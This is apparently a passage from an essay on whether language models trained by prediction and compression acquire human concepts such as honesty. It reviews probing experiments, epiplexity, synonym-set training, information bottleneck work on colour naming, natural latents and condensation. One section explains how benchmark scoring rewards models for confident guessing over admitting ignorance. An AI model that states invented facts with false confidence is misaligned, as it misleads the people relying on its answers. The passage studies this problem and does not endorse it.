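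When the finished model was given five new pairs of grids, it wrote a program that worked for all five in 92.4% of cases. Only about 10% of its programs were correct halfway through training, and 25% were correct three-quarters of the way through. The share then rose sharply to over 90%, while perplexity on the programs in the test set kept improving at its earlier rate. (Perplexity is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy, or roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.) A model's abilities can therefore change greatly while its loss falls steadily.

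Jin and Rinard recorded the model's internal activations as it wrote each command, to test whether it kept track of the robot. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict three things from the activations: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The best probe averaged 82.3% across the three. But because they trained the probe on the robot's intermediate states, the probe itself might have learned what the commands do. The activations might contain only a record of the commands so far, from which the probe computed the robot's state.

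They tested this by changing what the commands meant while keeping the model, its programs and its activations the same. In one version, left and right turns swapped meanings. In the other, every command took on the meaning of a different one, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. They worked out the robot's path under the new meanings and trained new probes to read that path from the same activations. If the activations only recorded the commands, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones.

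| Type of probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse under the new meanings. This gap, rather than the 82.3%, is the evidence for the model's own knowledge. The gap is small when left and right are swapped, as expected if the activations encode the robot's true path, because a capable probe can easily turn a path into its mirror image. It is wider when all the meanings are changed, but that may be partly because the scrambled paths are inherently harder to follow.

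Bender and Koller's concession about tests applied only to learners equipped to interpret them, but nobody told this model what the grids were for. The grids still tied the commands to their meanings, because they would have been different if "turn left" had meant "turn right".

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Jin and Rinard cite more direct evidence of use from the board game Othello. Other researchers had trained a model on lists of moves, and when they edited its internal representation of the board, its next moves fitted the edited board.

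### Good orbits without the law of gravity

Even a representation that guides a model's predictions may be of little help on a new task. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later derived those shapes from a law of force that also explained much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits well had also learned Newton's law. They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

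They then fine-tuned the model to output the force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. They applied software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and the software found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. Newton's force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. In one of the laws found for the model, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly.

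The comparison model had an advantage, because a list of positions contains little information about a planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. That mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun. But this advantage cannot be the whole explanation, since three of the five laws did not include distance.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where they could see more clearly what the models had learned. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time or more. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. Two different boards can permit the same next moves, so a model can confuse them without making its next prediction worse.

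They also tested whether the models relied on the board when learning a new task. They gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the models on a few examples, and had them label other games. Games that lead to the same board should get the same label, and games that lead to different boards should often get different ones. On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second. A transformer with no prior Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves made the model no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at distinguishing different ones.

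This is compatible with the experiment in which researchers edited a model's internal representation of the board. A model can use that representation to choose its next move even if further training doesn't build on it. A designer who fine-tunes a language model on honesty labels needs the model to use the relevant representation and also needs the fine-tuning to build on it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit model's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so at the start of training the model represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model's representation of the bins was still distorted, and a circular orbit mapped onto it broke up into four clouds of points. Without reliable distances,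 the model could not compute a force that depends on them.

They gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training sequences so that small errors would not build up. Transformers then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. Getting to Newton took one more change, which was to limit how far back the model could look. If $\mathbf r_t$ is a planet's position relative to the sun at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is a short interval, Newton's law gives

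$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ the sun's mass. Two positions are enough to predict a third, but only for a model that computes the last term, which comes from the sun's pull. A model with a long history to draw on can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. With a short history it cannot, and Liu and colleagues found that models limited in this way represented the forces.

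The amount of history thus determined which account of the orbits a model learned, although both accounts predict well. This fits Locatello and colleagues' finding that the factors behind data cannot be identified from the data alone. Liu and colleagues were looking for Newton's equation in idealised orbits around a sun of fixed mass, and they knew that the equation needs only two past positions. Nobody knows of a similar restriction that would lead a language model to represent honesty instead of something else that predicts the same text.

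### How much structure a learner can extract

Neither entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity measures how much a model can learn from data, since random noise scores highest on both. They also ignore the cost of computation. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", which counts only the structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they look for the program

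$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

The candidates are programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the time limit. $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using that program. Epiplexity is $|P^*|$, the length of the program that minimizes the sum of these terms, called the description length. The bits still needed to encode the data using $P^*$ are the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this learner.

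A string that keeps repeating 01 has very little time-bounded entropy or epiplexity. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that assigns heads and tails equal probability predicts them as well as any other program. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator also has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Although a short program produced it, no efficient learner can find the pattern.

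No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simplest method uses the loss curve:

$$|P| \approx \sum_i \left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(z_i)}\right).$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th piece of training data and $P_i$ is the model just before it trains on that piece. The sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens, the area is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The loss never falls on noise and falls almost at once on a trivial pattern, so the area is small in both cases.

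Finzi and colleagues say that this loss-curve estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result may not be a bound, and it doesn't guarantee a program that runs within the time limit. They also give a stricter method, which trains a student model on samples from a teacher model and counts the bits needed to specify those samples. The stricter method typically takes two to ten times as long. The loss-curve estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank data sets in a similar order.

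Data can have more epiplexity than the program that generated them. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid lives or dies at every step according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Someone with enough computing power can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rule a thousand times. Someone without it does better to learn which objects emerge, such as gliders that travel across the grid, and what happens when objects collide. Describing these objects and their collisions takes far more bits than stating the rule.

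Finzi and colleagues argue for this case but do not prove it, and their experiment used a simpler system, a row of cells that follows rule 54. As they increased the amount of compute, a transformer that directly predicted the final row extracted more structure. Beyond a certain amount, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because that model had learned the rule itself. The concepts a predictor forms therefore depend on how much it can compute as well as on its data. By the same reasoning, a model might form a concept of honesty because it is a useful shortcut for predicting what people write, even if no writer ever defined it.

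A lower loss does not always mean that a model has learned more. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the moves listed either before or after the final board. The board-first order is harder to predict because the model has to infer how the game reached that position, and it led to both higher loss and higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on either order solved chess puzzles equally well, but those trained on the board-first order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

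The designer still cannot use epiplexity to choose a training target. Finzi and colleagues state that it measures how much structure a model extracts, regardless of whether that structure is relevant to a given task. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout a corpus would barely change its epiplexity. A large archive of chess games could score far higher than a small set of carefully checked honest answers.

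### Rewarding sets of equivalent words

Several experiments in 2026 tried to put meaning into the training target by rewarding more than one word. Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, give the example of a passage that breaks off after "practice the following sun". A small version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each. The original text has "safety", so training pushes "protection" down just as it would push down a wrong word. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, replace the single word with a set $T^*$ of words that would fit the context equally well, and score the total probability of the set:

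$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = -\log_2 \sum_{t\in T^*} p(t).$$

With both words in the set, the loss in this example falls from 1.64 bits to 0.64 and no longer favours either word.

Ordinary training treats synonyms more fairly than the example suggests. "Protection" will appear in other passages like this one, and over enough of them, the model with the lowest cross-entropy gives each word a probability that matches its frequency in such passages. When examples are scarce, synonym sets can teach the model sooner that several words fit, but they also make its probabilities match the word frequencies in the text less closely.

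Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, had earlier trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on nouns along with their synonyms or broader terms, then fine-tuned it on seven sets of classification tasks. The results are less clear than their report that the concept-based models consistently beat ordinary next-token training. They trained eight concept-based variants on each of four data sets, so that approach had 32 chances of a high score, compared with eight for ordinary training. Even so, one ordinary model scored 87.2% on a test of entailment, higher than most of the concept-based models.

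Zhang and colleagues ran better-controlled comparisons on nine models with one to eight billion parameters, taking candidate synonyms from each model's own predictions. The training brought the models' measures of sentence similarity closer to people's and improved their answers to science questions but not to commonsense questions. Random sets of words worked less well, so the benefit depended on the words having related meanings. Perplexity over all tokens was about one to two points worse than after ordinary training on the same text.

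Zheng and Shani used a single list of 9,061 concepts for all their models. Language models and a lexical database supplied the synonyms, and another language model selected the ones that fitted each sentence. Across nine models and three alternatives, their method did better in 26 of 27 comparisons on science questions and 26 of 27 on classifying sentiment, emotion and toxicity. The gains over ordinary further training were modest: 0.5 to 1.9 points on the science questions and 0.5 to 1.0 on classification. Commonsense results were again about the same. For the smallest Llama model, perplexity over all tokens was 19.31, compared with 17.85 after ordinary training. The difference is 0.11 extra bits per token, more than a hundred times the saving from getting "not" right in the bridge report.

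When Zheng and Shani dropped the synonyms and gave extra weight to the original word in the same positions, their models did about as well on the later tasks. It is therefore unclear how much the synonyms contributed, and some of the benefit may come from concentrating on nouns, verbs and adjectives. In a similar check, Zhang and colleagues found that extra weight alone did less to bring the models into line with human judgements of similarity than the synonyms did, so the synonyms do seem to matter there.

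Whoever builds the sets also decides which differences in meaning count. In the sun example, the judging model accepted "protection", "prevention" and "care" as substitutes for "safety" but rejected "security". A judge might likewise accept "sincere" as a substitute for "honest", although a designer may want to distinguish them, since a sincere person can be careless with the facts. The method also doesn't help with the "not" in the bridge report, because it covers only nouns, verbs and adjectives. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the lost performance is on function words, which they describe as contributing less to the meaning of a sentence.

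### Why accurate predictors state falsehoods

Language models produce confident falsehoods even when every sentence in the training text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens. Suppose a model has to continue "She was born on" for someone whose birthday it can't know. A well-trained predictor spreads its probability over all 365 dates, which accurately expresses its ignorance. But a chatbot has to output something, so it picks one date and states it with as little hedging as the training text uses for true ones. The text has few examples of expressing uncertainty at that point, because writers who don't know someone's birthday rarely begin a sentence that way.

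Their proof compares producing answers with judging them. Imagine a classifier that sees a mixture of valid answers and randomly chosen errors, half of each, and has to tell them apart. Any language model can do this job if one counts an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of possible errors. A model that rarely produced errors would make a good classifier. So if good classification is impossible, the model must produce errors:

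$$\text{rate of false answers} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{classifier's error rate} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta.$$

$V$ is the number of valid answers, so $V/E$ is 1/364 for a birthday. The last term, $\delta$, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the data. Cross-entropy training tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could reduce its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

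Birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier can tell whether a birthday it has not learned is correct. From this, Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. They point out that a system could in principle avoid such errors by looking up the facts it has stored and otherwise replying "I don't know". But such a system would match the training text badly, so minimising cross-entropy does not lead to it.

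Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right beats admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

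$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. This rule rewards a model for being honest about its uncertainty, though whoever marks the answers still has to know which ones are right.

### What the strongest models can show

The best models of late 2026 can do far more than the small models in these experiments. The independent evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that, on tasks with checkable answers, public models succeed about half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These results make it hard to argue that systems built on next-token prediction learn only the surface of language.

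These achievements still don't show how much prediction contributed, because developers also train the models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded attempts, such as code that passes its tests or a proof that a checker accepts. Next-token prediction lacks these external checks. Pretraining supplies much of the knowledge that reinforcement learning builds on, so the finished model's abilities come from both. To separate their contributions, researchers would need to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, using tasks that the pretrained version can attempt without first learning to follow instructions.

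## Whether compression recovers human concepts

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and some theorists equate compression with understanding. In *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defended the thesis that "comprehension is compression", meaning that to understand many facts is to explain them with few assumptions. He treats a theory as a computer program that calculates observations. In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, Chaitin credits Gottfried Leibniz with noticing in 1686 that the notion of a theory is empty if theories can be as complicated as we like, because some theory then fits any data. A program that lists the observations fits them perfectly, but it is no shorter than the data and explains nothing.

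Chaitin's thesis is not enough for a designer who wants a system to learn her concept of honesty. Two systems might compress the same data equally well using different concepts, so she also needs a reason to think that compression leads to the concepts people have.

### Kepler and the stenographer

Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating recurring terms, but nobody would have understood the planets any better. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, use this contrast to argue that compression is a by-product of understanding, or its "representational shadow". In their account, a person understands a subject when she has a mental model of how its parts are related, and she doesn't need to store what the model lets her predict.

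They express this with the kind of two-part description length that defines epiplexity: the bits for a model $M$ plus the bits for the data $D$ given the model. The model compresses the data when

$$L(M) + L(D\mid M) < L(D).$$

The total number of bits saved does not show whether a compressor has found Kepler's laws or just a shorthand for the wording. Suppose a catalogue contains 10,000 planetary positions of 20 bits each and another 200,000 bits of headings and stock phrases. If Kepler's laws fix the first 12 bits of every position, they save 120,000 bits, minus the few needed to state the laws. A shorthand that shrinks the wording by 60% saves about the same amount. But Kepler's laws also predict where Venus will be next year, while the shorthand works only on other texts with similar wording.

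Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression always reflects some structure, but not always structure in the subject matter. Even a zip program captures patterns in how strings of characters recur. We therefore have to ask whether a language model has compressed its text by capturing the world that people wrote about, their grammar, or just their habits of phrasing.

Queloz and Beckmann also explain why human understanding tends to be simple. People have limited memories, need to show others that they can be trusted on a subject, and have to teach what they know. A few clear principles meet all these needs. A system trained only to predict doesn't need to explain itself or teach anyone, so Queloz and Beckmann expect its understanding to be "opaque", with accurate predictions that come from a model too complicated to put into words. Their argument is philosophical and they offer no experiment,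 but it gives the designer a reason to doubt that a network that understands the same subject as she does will divide it up the same way.

### One bit of memory for four animals

Unlike Chaitin's thesis, the information bottleneck provides a way to specify what a compression is for. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) starts from the observation that nobody can summarise data well without defining what is relevant. A transcript of a speech recording is far smaller than the sound file and keeps every word, but it is useless for identifying the speaker. An older approach, rate-distortion theory, requires a formula that scores how bad each kind of error is, and the engineer rarely knows the right one. With the information bottleneck, she instead chooses a relevance variable, a second variable about which the summary has to keep information.

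Let $X$ be the data, $T$ the compressed version and $Y$ the relevance variable. The method looks for the way of assigning data to summaries that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term counts the bits the summary keeps about the data, and the second counts the bits it keeps about the relevance variable. The trade-off parameter $\beta$ sets how many extra bits about the data the summary can keep for each extra bit about the relevance variable. At $\beta = 0$, the best summary puts everything in one group. As $\beta$ grows, the best summary makes finer distinctions.

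For example, suppose a system sees a shark, a dolphin, a wolf or a rabbit, each equally often. Identifying the animal takes two bits, but the system has only one bit of memory, so it can sort the animals into two equal groups. The shark belongs with the wolf if the relevance variable is danger, and with the dolphin if it is habitat. The table gives the scores for $\beta = 3$, where lower is better.

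| Grouping | Bits of memory | Score if danger is relevant | Score if habitat is relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shark and wolf, dolphin and rabbit | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Shark and dolphin, wolf and rabbit | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Shark and rabbit, dolphin and wolf | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four separate | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Each of the three even splits uses exactly one bit, so compression alone gives no reason to prefer one over another. The designer's intention enters when she chooses the relevance variable $Y$, which determines that the shark goes with the wolf. But swapping the names of the two groups changes none of the scores, so the system also needs an anchor to identify which group to run away from.

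The parameter $\beta$ matters more when relevance is a matter of degree. Suppose the chance of an attack is 90% for the shark, 70% for the wolf, and 10% for each of the other two. Separating the shark from the wolf costs half a bit of memory on average and gains only 0.023 bits about attacks, so it pays only if $\beta$ is above about 21. Separating the dolphin from the rabbit never pays, since both imply the same risk. Tishby and colleagues prove that the best assignment has this form in general:

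$$p(t\mid x)\;\propto\; p(t)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\, D\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid t)\big)\big).$$

An item is likely to join a group whose members have similar implications for $Y$, as measured by KL divergence. Tishby and colleagues derived this measure from the choice of relevance variable rather than assuming it.

The method requires the joint probabilities of $X$ and $Y$, so someone has to record which animals attacked, in the case of danger, or which answers were honest, in the case of honesty. If the designer's markers of honesty reward confidence, the bottleneck will efficiently preserve information about confidence.

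### Colour names across languages

Some languages name colours with a few broad terms and others with many narrow ones. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, tested whether these naming systems are efficient compressions. Their data came from speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies, who had named 330 colour chips, and from speakers of American English.

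In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and picks a word, and a listener infers the colour from the word. The speaker's idea of a colour is slightly blurred, so each colour chip's meaning is a bell-shaped cloud around it in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match the differences people see. The complexity of a naming system is the mutual information between meanings and words. Its accuracy is the mutual information between words and colours, so the colour the speaker has in mind is the relevance variable. For each value of $\beta$, the researchers calculated the system with the best trade-off between complexity and accuracy.

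All the languages came close to the theoretical limit. The average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by counting the common colour terms. Their categories also resembled those of the ideal system with the same $\beta$. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average difference was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the earlier theory. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018) tested the model on languages held out when estimating how often people need to talk about each colour, and reports that small changes in $\beta$ account for much of the variation between languages. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the approach beyond colour and finds that it captures some aspects of how languages build up their animal names.

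This is good evidence that efficient compression can produce human concepts, but an important part of the input came from people. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) point out in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* that if each meaning always gets the same word, the complexity term depends only on how often speakers use each word. A system that gives neighbouring shades the same name is therefore exactly as complex as one that scatters each name across the colour chart, as long as the words are equally common in both. The same was true of the three even splits of the animals. Compact categories score better because of the accuracy term and the blurred meanings, and the blur comes from measurements of human colour vision.

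A different relevance variable gives a different result. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* describes an attempt to derive colour terms from the task of recognising photographed objects, such as apples and bananas, by their average colour. The attempt had some success in finding colour classes, but it also had acknowledged shortcomings.

Communication may also play a part, as Queloz and Beckmann's argument would suggest. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one had to tell the other which colour it had seen. The networks' naming systems balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This depended on the networks communicating in discrete symbols, as people do with words. A language model's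 internal states are lists of continuous numbers, so its concepts need not be similarly restricted.

### Whether language models arrive at the same colour terms

Language models learn colour words from human text, but they lack human vision and nobody trains them on the bottleneck objective. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) first asked 39 models from six families to name the 330 colour chips in English. They gave the models a list of allowed terms and presented each colour as red, green and blue values, or as an image if the model could process one.

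Many models used simpler colour-naming systems than English speakers do. None matched English exactly, though Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close. Larger models and those fine-tuned to follow instructions usually did better, but Llama 3.3 did poorly despite having 70 billion parameters and instruction tuning. OLMo 2's agreement with English rose only slightly during pretraining, and most of the improvement came with instruction tuning. The model may have learned about colours through next-token prediction but been unable to use that knowledge in this task until later, or it may have learned about them later. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

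The second experiment tested whether models would create efficient categories of their own. Imel and Zaslavsky copied a study from 2013 in which people learned made-up colour words from a few examples, named all 330 chips, and passed some of their answers on to the next person. Over thirteen generations, random systems had come to resemble real languages. The version for language models worked like this:

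1. Assign made-up words such as "tovo" and "feglu" to the chips at random.
2. Show a model a sample of these pairs, describing each colour only as a list of "features".
3. Have the model name every chip using the made-up words.
4. Draw a new sample from its answers, show it to a fresh copy of the model, and repeat.

Imel and Zaslavsky ran this with Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, allowing between two and fourteen words. All four models moved towards the theoretical limit, mostly within about four generations. Only Gemini produced the full human range, from simple systems to complex ones, while the other three settled on simple systems. With fourteen words, the model has to generalise from 84 examples in its prompt, and the researchers suggest that the weaker models couldn't do this well enough. Much stronger models now exist, so the failure of those three is weak evidence of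 what current systems would do.

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the successful models have their own bias towards efficient categories and are not merely imitating their training data. The made-up words rule out simple copying, but colours are often written as three numbers between 0 and 1, so a model might recognise the format and use colour categories it had learned from people. A further test makes this more plausible. Gemini struggled when the researchers gave it circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke, described as pairs of numbers. They suggest that the web probably contains no text linking such numbers to what people see, whereas it contains plenty about colours. Gemini did form tidy categories when it saw images of the circles, so it has some tendency to group similar things together, but the information about which things are similar still has to come from human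 text or pictures.

### Whether models compress more than people do

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares people and models on everyday categories such as birds and furniture. The human data are three psychology data sets from the 1970s, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They record how typical of its category people judged each item to be; a robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The model data are embeddings of the same items from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

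The first question was whether the models' embeddings fall into human categories. The researchers used k-means to sort the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured how well the two groupings agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, a 2018 model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. In OLMo-7B, agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 during the first 100,000 training steps, so next-token prediction alone can produce recognisable categories.

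These figures need some caution because choosing the layer that agrees best with people makes the agreement look stronger than it would if the layer were chosen without knowing the human categories. The main text also reports an average of about 0.45 for embeddings from the models' input layer, but no individual model scores above 0.29 on any data set in the appendix, and the paper does not explain the difference.

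The second question was about typicality. Shani and colleagues compared how close the embeddings of an item and its category are, such as "robin" and "bird", with people's ratings of how typical the item is. In the input layer, the correlations were below 0.2 for most models that generate text. Word2Vec, a much older method that learns one fixed vector per word, did better, at 0.35 to 0.44. But the distance between two vectors is an indirect test, because a model could correctly answer that robins are more typical birds than penguins while encoding that information in some other way.

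For the third question, Shani and colleagues scored each way of grouping the items by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\cdot\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the number of bits that an item's cluster $C$ reveals about which item it is. The second is the average squared distance between an item's embedding $e_i$ and the centre of its cluster, $\bar e_c$. With $\beta = 1$, the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that preserve more meaning.

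The measure does not support that conclusion. Shani and colleagues state that they had no external relevance variable and used closeness within clusters instead. They measured closeness in each model's own embeddings, and k-means is designed to minimize those distances. The human categories come from people who never saw the embeddings. A model's clusters therefore have a large advantage unrelated to how much the model or the people compress.

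Suppose a model places the four animals on a plane, with habitat at +2 or −2 on one axis and danger at +1 or −1 on the other. Grouping by habitat leaves each animal one unit from its cluster's centre, and grouping by danger leaves each animal two units away.

| Grouping | Bits | Average squared distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By habitat | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| By danger | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A person who groups the animals by danger gets the worse score, although she compresses them as much, because this model's embeddings spread the animals out less by danger than along the other axis. If the axes were swapped, she would get the better score. The scores also depend on the units, because multiplying every embedding by ten multiplies the squared distances by a hundred and leaves the bits unchanged.

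Zaslavsky and colleagues found human colour categories close to optimal when measured in a space based on human vision, while Shani and colleagues found human categories inefficient when measured in models' embedding spaces. The two results are compatible, since each set of categories looks efficient by the standards of the system that formed it. A fairer comparison would fix a relevance variable in advance, such as whether an animal lays eggs or what people use a piece of furniture for, and count how many bits about it each set of categories preserves. Shani and colleagues did show that model embeddings and human judgements differ within categories. They also found no significant correlation between $\mathcal{L}$ and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, across 13 models, which is further reason not to treat a low $\mathcal{L}$ as a sign of better or worse understanding.

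### Natural latents

The experiments show that models and people often arrive at similar concepts. Some alignment researchers have tried to prove that, under certain conditions, they must. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two learners that predict the same observations equally well but may explain them differently. Each learner's model contains latent variables, which are quantities the learner does not observe directly but uses to explain its observations. For example, temperature is a latent variable for someone who sees only thermometer readings. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one learner's latent variables must be a function of the other's.

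Suppose the observations come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation.** Once someone knows $\Lambda$, neither part tells her anything more about the other, so $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)=0$.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$.

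A bag holds two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it 200 times. The first hundred tosses are almost certainly enough to identify the kind of coin, and so are the second hundred. Given the kind, the two sets of tosses are independent. The kind of coin is therefore a natural latent. If there were only two tosses, they would still be independent given the kind, but neither would identify it.

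The central theorem is that if one learner's variable $\Lambda_A$ satisfies mediation and another's $\Lambda_B$ satisfies redundancy, then $\Lambda_A$ determines $\Lambda_B$. To prove this, suppose someone knows $\Lambda_A$ but is still unsure of $\Lambda_B$. By redundancy, she could work out $\Lambda_B$ from $X_1$, and would then know something new about $X_2$, because $X_2$ must give the same value of $\Lambda_B$. But under mediation, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$ once $\Lambda_A$ is known, so she can't have been unsure of $\Lambda_B$.

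The result survives small errors. If the two parts still share at most $\varepsilon$ bits given $\Lambda_A$, and each part leaves at most $\delta$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda_B$, then

$$H(\Lambda_B\mid\Lambda_A)\le \varepsilon+2\delta.$$

If both variables meet both conditions exactly, each determines the other, so they differ only by a relabelling. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee that one learner can translate the other's variables.

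Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. One example is the system that obeys the designer 90% of the time, with her instruction as $X_1$ and its action as $X_2$. Any instruction can occur with any action, so a variable that can be determined from each one alone must be constant. A constant fails mediation because it doesn't account for the 0.531 bits of mutual information between instruction and action. The theorem also assumes that both learners make the same predictions and that someone has divided the observations into parts. A different division can produce different natural latents, or none.

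### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation* (2025) studies how to store information about many variables so that anyone can answer a question about any of them while reading as little as possible. Ordinary compression produces a single file, and a reader may have to unpack all of it to answer one question. In a condensation, each stored item has a tag listing the variables it helps to determine, and a reader with a question reads every item tagged with any variable she is asking about. On average, she must read at least as many bits as the entropy of the answer. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every question.

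With two variables, there are three kinds of item: one for the first variable alone, one for the second alone, and one for both. In a perfect condensation, the item for both is a natural latent. Either variable alone determines everything in it, since otherwise someone asking about only one variable would read wasted bits. It also captures everything the variables have in common, since otherwise someone asking about both would read the same information twice. Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations agree, up to relabelling, on what any group of variables has in common, and that nearly perfect condensations approximately agree.

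Condensation's efficiency measures can be calculated for any way of storing the data, unlike the conditions for natural latents. The obedient system is an example in which no perfect condensation exists.

| What the shared item contains | Bits read for the instruction | Bits read for the action | Bits read for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The instruction | 1 | 1.469 | 1.469 |
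| The action | 1.469 | 1 | 1.469 |
| The minimum possible | 1 | 1 | 1.469 |

The second row treats the instruction as the common concept and records separately whether the system obeyed, so someone who wants only the action has to read both items. The third row treats the action as the common concept, so someone who wants only the instruction has to read both items. These arrangements are equally good, but the instruction and the action differ one time in ten. Learners who organise their knowledge this well can therefore still disagree about the common concept. The theorem allows this because both arrangements are well short of perfect.

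### What is only conjectured about human values

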